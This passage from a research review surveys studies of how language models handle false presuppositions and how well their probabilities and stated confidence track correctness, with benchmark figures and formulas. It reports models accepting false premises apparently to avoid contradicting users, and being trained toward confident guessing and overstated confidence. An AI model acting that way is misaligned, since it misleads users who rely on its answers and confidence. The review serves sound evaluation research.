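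In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tested four older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, on five statements, each from a different category and one of them vague. They gave each model every statement five times. They asked for separate scores from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and told the models that the scores need not sum to 1.

"John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall" received an average indeterminacy score of 0.345, the lowest of the five. But "therefore" turns the statement into an inference, so it is unclear what the models were rating.

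The liar sentence and "The number of stars in the universe is even" both had an average indeterminacy score of 0.865. The first arguably has no truth value, while the second has one that nobody knows. The score could hardly have distinguished them, because the prompt defined indeterminacy as the degree to which a truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain".

The models rated the two statements differently even when their scores had to sum to 1, although Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that models can express more without that constraint. The liar sentence received 0.90 for "uncertain". The statement about the stars received 0.48, with the remaining 0.52 split fairly evenly between true and false, which is a reasonable way to rate an unknown fact. But one statement of each kind is too few to show that the models recognise the difference in general.

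### False presuppositions in questions

Researchers have tested larger and newer models on questions that presuppose something false. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example "How old is the king of France?" A good reply points out that France has no king. A model can give that reply by recognising that "France has a king" is false, which Russell and Strawson both accept, without classifying "The king of France is 65" as false or as neither true nor false. Answering "65" doesn't necessarily mean that a model has missed a truth-value gap either, since it may lack the relevant knowledge or tend not to correct users.

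*AbstentionBench*, a broader test, combines false premises with unknown answers, subjective questions and outdated information. Models should avoid a definite answer in all these cases, so a good score does not show that a model can tell ignorance from a missing truth value. Larger size helped little among the 20 models tested.

Two studies from 2025 make up the FLEX benchmark, which is in German and about politics. For the first, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions that falsely implied a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience applauded when a left-wing politician "stopped her magic show" at the far-right AfD's conference. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84.1% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 15.6% and Mistral 7B in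 2.4%.

Some of these questions used verbs like "stop" to create the presupposition, as in "Mary has stopped smoking". GPT-4o rejected the presupposition in 89.9% of them. The plausibility of the event mattered more than the grammar. GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as magic shows, but only 73.7% of those about ordinary ones, such as speeches.

Lachenmaier and colleagues' second study used questions that presupposed false claims about the parties' policies. GPT-4o rejected only 38.1% of these claims, went along with 41.4%, and gave unclear answers to the rest. The researchers also asked about each policy directly six times. Even when GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false presupposition on all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions, so ignorance cannot explain all of its failures. The researchers suspect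 that the models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of the direct questions when the correct answer was yes, but on only 63.6% when it was no.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar difference with more than 60,000 invented terms. Its 21 models often recognised that something did not exist when asked directly, but did worse when a question assumed it existed and asked about its other attributes. But asking directly does not always help. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked models whether the premises of real Reddit questions were sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84, so it accepted most of both.

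Models that reason before answering do somewhat better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded the requests in five ways, from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

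The same study included some claims labelled "mixed", for which the right response was to neither agree nor disagree. Reasoning lowered accuracy on these claims in four of the six models. Accuracy fell most for GPT-OSS 20B, from 25.7% to 7.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 18.5% to 5.0%. Step-by-step reasoning also made models more likely to give a definite verdict in HomogeneityNLI. But a mixed claim may still be true or false, since the evidence can be divided either way.

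Some recent models reject faulty questions much more often than earlier ones. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then challenged more than 70% of these prompts, and later more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object.

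A high rejection rate is useful only if the model also accepts questions with true presuppositions. The FLEX studies report results only for false presuppositions, so a model that rejected every question would have scored 100%. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured both kinds of error and found that methods for catching more false presuppositions usually also made models reject more true ones.

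In one test, models checked individual presuppositions of questions about cancer. Without reasoning or outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With web search, on a different set of general factual questions, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

Wang and colleagues estimate from 100 real conversations that about 13% of users' questions contain a false presupposition. If 13% of the presuppositions about cancer were false, Gemini's overall accuracy without evidence would be

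$$0.13 \times 0.93 + 0.87 \times 0.33 \approx 0.41$$

A model that accepted every presupposition would be right 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to fact-checking that treats unknown statements as false because they cannot be proved.

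## Whether output probabilities track correctness

A model that accepts a false presupposition may still give its answer a low probability. If these probabilities match how often answers are right, software could use them to flag doubtful answers, even when the model words those answers confidently. The two match closely in many base models, but often less closely after post-training or when the model reasons step by step.

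In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues ran influential early tests on four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. A letter is one token, so a model does not have to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest model was well calibrated in this format. Calibration error usually fell as models got larger and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

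Accuracy and calibration both dropped when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. A model can rank listed options by comparing them with each other, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that all the others are wrong. Later models similarly tend to underuse the answer "neither", although "none of the above" only means that the right answer is missing from the list.

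### Rating a proposed answer

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the name P(True) for the probability the model assigned to "(A)".

Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 solved examples from the same task, it was reasonably well calibrated. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models, perhaps because a model rates its own mistakes as plausible.

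Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, the model might see the list Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and then be asked whether "James Monroe" is right. The list gives the model some information about how often its sampled answers agree, which a single answer does not. The benefit was smaller for computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems, where answers are long.

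The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues take as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

### Predicting whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output on the model learned to predict these labels, and the loss on this question is lowest when the predicted probability is 20/30, or about 0.67.

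The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although its P(IK) training had used only questions without articles.

P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often not on other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four tasks together. Maths word problems were new to the model in both cases.

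| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model separated the arithmetic questions it could answer from the others even better than it did for trivia, but its Brier score was worse because its confidence levels were poorly calibrated. When the model was asked to supply the last word of a passage, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, resulting in a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Training on more tasks changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on maths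 word problems.

To check whether P(IK) reflects only how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only model B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the difference of about 6 percentage points is small.

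### Why prediction loss produces calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training. For part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it plots the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D against how often each choice was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Both versions scored equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, so a loss of knowledge probably does not explain the change.

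The base model is well calibrated because of how pre-training works. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 yes–no questions to which a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, but the text answers "Yes" to only 600 of them. The model's average loss on these questions, calculated as in the Great Wall example, is 1.004 bits. If it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.6 on all of them instead, the loss would fall to 0.971 bits, the minimum for any single probability. The model can therefore lower its loss by replacing 0.7 with 0.6, without learning which 600 questions have the answer "Yes". Training tends to make such easy improvements, and once it has made them all, the model is calibrated.

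Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument with calculus. In the two-outcome case, let $q$ be the share of questions with the answer "Yes", and multiply the odds of "Yes" by a factor $s$. If the loss uses natural logarithms, its slope at $s = 1$ is

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = c - q$$

The slope equals confidence minus frequency. Here it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a small reduction in $s$ lowers the loss. If the slope is not zero, the model is not at a minimum. The argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make this adjustment, and on the answers in the text being the ones that count as right.

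Kalai and colleagues apply the rescaling to all responses whose probability exceeds a threshold, a weaker condition than a low ECE. Even a model that has learned nothing about language and gives every possible text the same probability would meet it.

### From words to meanings

The yes–no example involves a single token, but a correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and the training loss doesn't group those wordings together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how a base model can still be calibrated over meanings.

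For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. For factual questions answered in full sentences, another language model shortened each answer and grouped those with the same meaning. For most maths problems, a program extracted the final answer. The model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that fall in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group contains the correct answer.

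Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of a certain kind would lower its loss. Each rule makes every wording in the largest group more or less likely by the same factor, which depends only on the group's probability. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 is again such a rule, but it is harder to follow because the model writes one token at a time. It has to change each token's probability according to where the answer is heading:

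$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\bigl[1 + (r-1)\,g\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the factor applied to the wordings in the largest group, and $g$ is the probability that an answer continuing with this token ends up in that group.

Suppose half of a model's answers to the *Fight Club* question begin "It was" and name Fincher 90% of the time, while the other half begin "The director was" and name him 50% of the time. Fincher's total is 70%. Lowering it to 60% requires $r = 0.643$, which multiplies the weight of "It" by 0.68 and the weight of "The" by 0.82. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the probability of "It" falls from 50% to 45%. The model can make this change only if it has some estimate of $g$ before it writes the first word.

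The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across different meanings. The model doesn't need to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues have not proved every step of the argument. They assume that pre-training finds all the improvements that are easy for a model to learn, which earlier mathematical work only partly supports.

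To test the condition, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' final answers immediately. They tested one-word answers, full sentences and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Where the add-on predicted the model's answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

Their main results come from more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both trivia and maths, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they tested multiple-choice questions.

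The table gives calibration errors, on a smoothed version of ECE, for two Qwen3 models on mostly competition-level maths problems.

| Form of answer | 8B, base | 8B, post-trained | 14B, base | 14B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Step by step | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.947 means that the model is almost certain of nearly every answer and is right at most about 5% of the time. The requirement to answer in a word or phrase may partly explain this. Qwen models sometimes did not follow it and wrote out their reasoning, so Nakkiran and colleagues discarded long responses. But the error is also large when the answers are full sentences.

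### What post-training changes

Nakkiran and colleagues say in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration. But one of their own comparisons suggests that the kind of training matters. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned only on example responses were both better calibrated than a version that had additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

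Training on examples uses the same prediction loss as pre-training, so it still favours calibrated probabilities. Rewards do not. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "Yes" is right for 60% of a group of questions that it cannot tell apart. If it answers "Yes" with probability $c$, its average reward is

$$R(c) = 0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

The reward is highest at $c = 1$, while the prediction loss is lowest at $c = 0.6$. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to answer "Yes" every time, so its sampled agreement rises to 100% even though it is right only 60% of the time.

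*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives a similar explanation, called preference collapse, for the effect of training on human preferences. The model concentrates its probability on preferred answers and neglects others that may also be correct.

The way tests are usually scored adds to the problem. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

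Post-training can distort a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback seemed badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a 95% to 5% split between two answers becomes about 76% to 24%, and the order of the answers stays the same. These models' main fault was therefore that their probabilities were too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature cannot repair.

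Studies from 2026 show that newer post-training methods can still harm calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Training Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems made it more accurate, but also raised its average confidence on a set of competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly all its answers had almost the same confidence. The study's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Methods that corrected the overconfidence during training made the model less accurate.

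Developers can instead leave the post-trained model as it is and correct its probabilities afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to guide this correction, with models of up to 27 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration will keep getting worse until developers measure and reward it.

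They also report that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. The chat format may therefore bias measures such as P(True), in which a model judges what it has just written. These studies used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, whose calibration could be better or worse.

### Step-by-step reasoning

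Reasoning before answering weakens the match between probability and correctness, even in base models. The Qwen3 base models had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 on maths problems when they answered directly, but about 0.20 when they reasoned first. A model that needs several steps usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so it does not meet the condition in the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that this is also why reasoning is useful, since it lets the model reach answers it could not have given immediately.

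The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions to a problem reach the right answer. The most common answer is then right, but the model's confidence, measured as the share of solutions that agree on it, is only 60%. If the same happens on most problems, the model will be right nearly every time it is 60% confident. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on primary-school maths problems but overconfident on the competition problems, so users cannot apply one correction to all reasoning models and tasks.

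### Unfamiliar questions

A base model can be calibrated about a fact it has never seen. If it gives each possible birthday of an obscure person a probability of 1/365, its confidence is appropriately low. But when someone asks for the date, the software still samples one, and it is almost certainly wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that calibrated base models must make a certain number of such errors. Kalai and colleagues later wrote that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

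Asking a model the same question several times can reveal this kind of ignorance when a single answer would not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Calibration is less certain when the questions differ from the training text, as the results for P(IK) on new tasks show. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions where the most common answer in the training text is often wrong, but they didn't test this. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it could see the possible answers, so calibration on it may depend on whether the model chooses an answer or produces one.

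### Long answers

In pre-training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it writes a long answer, it increasingly relies on its own earlier tokens, and small errors can accumulate. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studies this by comparing two averages:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr]$$

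Both use the model's probabilities $\hat p$, but $H$ is the model's average uncertainty over its own text and $L$ is its average loss on text from people. Earlier work found that as the model's text gets longer, its uncertainty per token rises and the quality of the text falls.

Cao measured this in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models accumulate errors at about the same rate as smaller ones. The usual remedy is to exclude unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does, which improves the text but makes it less varied. Cao measured how closely the models' text resembles human text, which is only indirect evidence about whether long answers are correct.

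### Questions with several right answers

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers assumes that only one answer is correct. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show that this measure can be too low when several answers are correct. If a model names acetaminophen in 18 of 20 answers about the active ingredient in Tylenol, its confidence is 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it might name acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Again 18 of the 20 answers are right, but the confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

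Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many asked for a person who had received a certain award between two dates, so changing the dates changed the number of right answers. These are the average results for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent:

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampled agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
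| Output probability of the answer | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Average agreement was close to accuracy when questions had one right answer, but 26 percentage points below accuracy when they had six. P(True) changed much less because it is measured on one answer at a time, but it was too high throughout.

Larger models were affected more. Agreement among sampled answers fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model and 5.6 points for the 8B model when questions had six right answers instead of one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model is less confident because it knows more of the right answers and so alternates between them.

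When a question has many right answers, a model can be right far more often than it gives any one answer. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones. A model that picks numbers at random will be right 74% of the time, since 74 of the 100 numbers are composite, but any particular number will make up only about 1% of its sampled answers.

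Wang and colleagues propose adding up the output probabilities of the different sampled answers instead of using only that of the most common answer. This gave better results on mixed sets of questions and still worked well when there was only one right answer. The method relies on wrong answers having low probabilities, because it adds up compatible answers, such as two drugs that both relieve headaches, in the same way as incompatible ones, such as two directors who cannot both have made *Fight Club*.

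## Whether stated confidence can be relied on

Users usually see a model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", rather than its output probabilities. It is doubtful whether such a figure reports a belief, but it would still be useful if about nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence were right. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

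### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered a set of analyses. In most of the tests, they prompted the model to reason briefly, answer, and give the probability that it was right. For multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option.

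Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely between the sets. These are averages over the 11 models, in per cent:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 82.0 | 94.4 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 60.6 | 53.4 |
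| Rating proposed answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance exam | 84.0 | 58.6 |

Accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on the logic puzzles than on the science trivia, but confidence was only 7 points lower. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that stated 85% confidence every time would be overconfident on any test where it scored below 85% and underconfident on any test where it scored higher.

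How hard a question is depends on the model, and comparing models by stated confidence alone can favor the less accurate one. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles and stated 86% confidence on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 97% and stated 82%.

On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the proposed answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were right. The prompt told the models that these answers were their own, which may have raised their stated confidence, since post-trained models tend to trust an answer more when the conversation presents it as theirs. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them, so the study can't show whether models hedge when they should.

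Models have looked most overconfident on questions that experts wrote to defeat them. The leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports a calibration error like ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. In August 2025, the most accurate model answered 25% of the questions correctly and had an error of 50 percentage points. The least accurate answered 3% correctly and had an error of 89 points. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues had noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that those two reasoning models had much lower errors than earlier ones.

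The way Scale AI chose the questions makes models look more overconfident than they are. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, it would state 90% confidence and score zero. Other models that make the same mistakes would look overconfident too.

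### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They tell a model, for example, that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a guess of $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

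$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a 25-year-old man reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that he dies at that age if he reaches it. For a guess of 78 and a margin of 5, the sum runs from 73 to 83. Because the researchers know this probability, they can check a single stated figure, which is impossible with ordinary questions.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

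The averages hide a large difference between the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the six others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated and real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
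| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Share of figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

In the fifth row, difficulty is 1 minus the probability of the best possible guess. A value of 0 in that row means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when the questions get harder, and a value of 1 means that confidence does not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a value of 0.996 and stated an average confidence of 80%.

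The reasoning models may be better calibrated partly because they remember the life tables, which are public. Another language model judged that about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, clearly used specific values from the tables. But the two Claude reasoning models almost never did so, and their ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06 were still lower than that of any chat model. Size and age may also matter, because the chat models include small and older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B.

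Reasoning models were not well calibrated on every task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, solved 42% of the logic puzzles and stated 81%.

### Fifteen newer models and a low baseline

*Confidence Bench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) covers 15 mostly newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions describe physical scenes, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. This report counts these as unknown rather than indeterminate, because the kiosk did have a colour.

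The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better. For comparison, someone who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% can expect a score of

$$0.25\,(0.25-1)^2 + 0.75\,(0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. That doesn't prove they were badly calibrated, because a model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.24. The random guesser scores better only because a guess among four options is usually wrong, so its outcome is easier to predict than that of an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

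This explanation does not account for the result of the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had a Brier score of 0.367. The refinement part of a Brier score can't exceed 0.25, so the calibration part must be at least 0.117, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of at least 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Nearly all of this model's stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

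According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, getting 82.7% right, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with the lowest Brier score. Their Brier scores hardly differed, though, since both round to 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only about 70% of the time but scored 0.105, almost as good as the two best models. Stating 70% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.21, so the volunteer's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, partly because it is easy to see that nobody could look up the kiosk.

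The models also identified the unknowable questions. The better models mostly stated about 25% confidence on them but got considerably more than 25% right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do not explain why. The wrong options may have been less plausible than intended, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company and generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when its reasoning setting went from low to standard, but the high setting gave 0.121. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. So it would be unsafe to assume that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 state reliable confidence figures just because they are more capable. Developers' own reports often omit calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in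 the nine they examined, which included those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### A signal that the stated figure leaves out

A model that states a poor confidence estimate may still contain the information needed for a better one. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). They asked each model in one prompt only to solve a problem, and in another only to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100.

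Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe on activations from the first prompt, recorded before the model began to answer. The probe predicted how often the model would get the question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe, trained on activations from the rating prompt, predicted the figure the model would state.

If $w_a$ is the direction of the accuracy probe and $w_c$ that of the confidence probe, the cosine of the angle between them is

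$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the direction that predicts stated confidence and the accuracy probe's direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so the two were almost at right angles or further apart. An activation can therefore move a long way along the confidence direction and barely change the accuracy probe's reading. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about its accuracy that doesn't inform the confidence it states.

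The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. So Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, compared with 79° for random sets. The two signals therefore seem about as unrelated as random directions, at least when they come from different prompts.

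The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference between average activations, the cosine reached 0.26 with the rating prompt but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and a solution, so that higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But the combined prompt puts the rating first, and they describe taking the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating.

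### Steering the stated figure

To connect the two signals, Miao and Ungar first needed a way to change what a model states. They gave it the same questions with 11 different notes, ranging from cautious to confident. For each question they subtracted the average activation behind figures below 25% from the average behind figures above 75%, and they averaged the differences over all questions to get a steering vector $v$. While the model writes its rating, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation:

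$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, \bar n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\bar n$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On maths problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 29% with $\alpha = -0.5$ and 71% with $\alpha = 0.5$. Vectors from maths problems also worked on trivia, though only weakly in Qwen.

The full method treats each question separately. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and a table of earlier results gives the value of $\alpha$ that produces this figure on average. If the probe estimates 29% for a maths problem, for example, Llama gets $\alpha = -0.5$. The model then rates its confidence with this steering and solves the problem in a separate run without it, so the steering can't damage the solution. These are the results on maths problems:

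| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures in their table range from 3.4 times for Qwen to 10.6 times for Mistral.

The confidence the model states after steering is essentially the probe's estimate, which software could show users directly. The method therefore shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model has learned to assess itself. The estimate is also for the question rather than the particular answer. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the method aims for 50% whether the attempt the user sees is right or wrong. Miao and Ungar add that the result may not hold for larger models, and users of closed models can't access the activations.

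### Training models to state better figures

Developers can also reward a model for stating accurate figures. Wang and colleagues, who pointed out that a constant confidence can bring the ECE to zero, studied several such rewards. One of them combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

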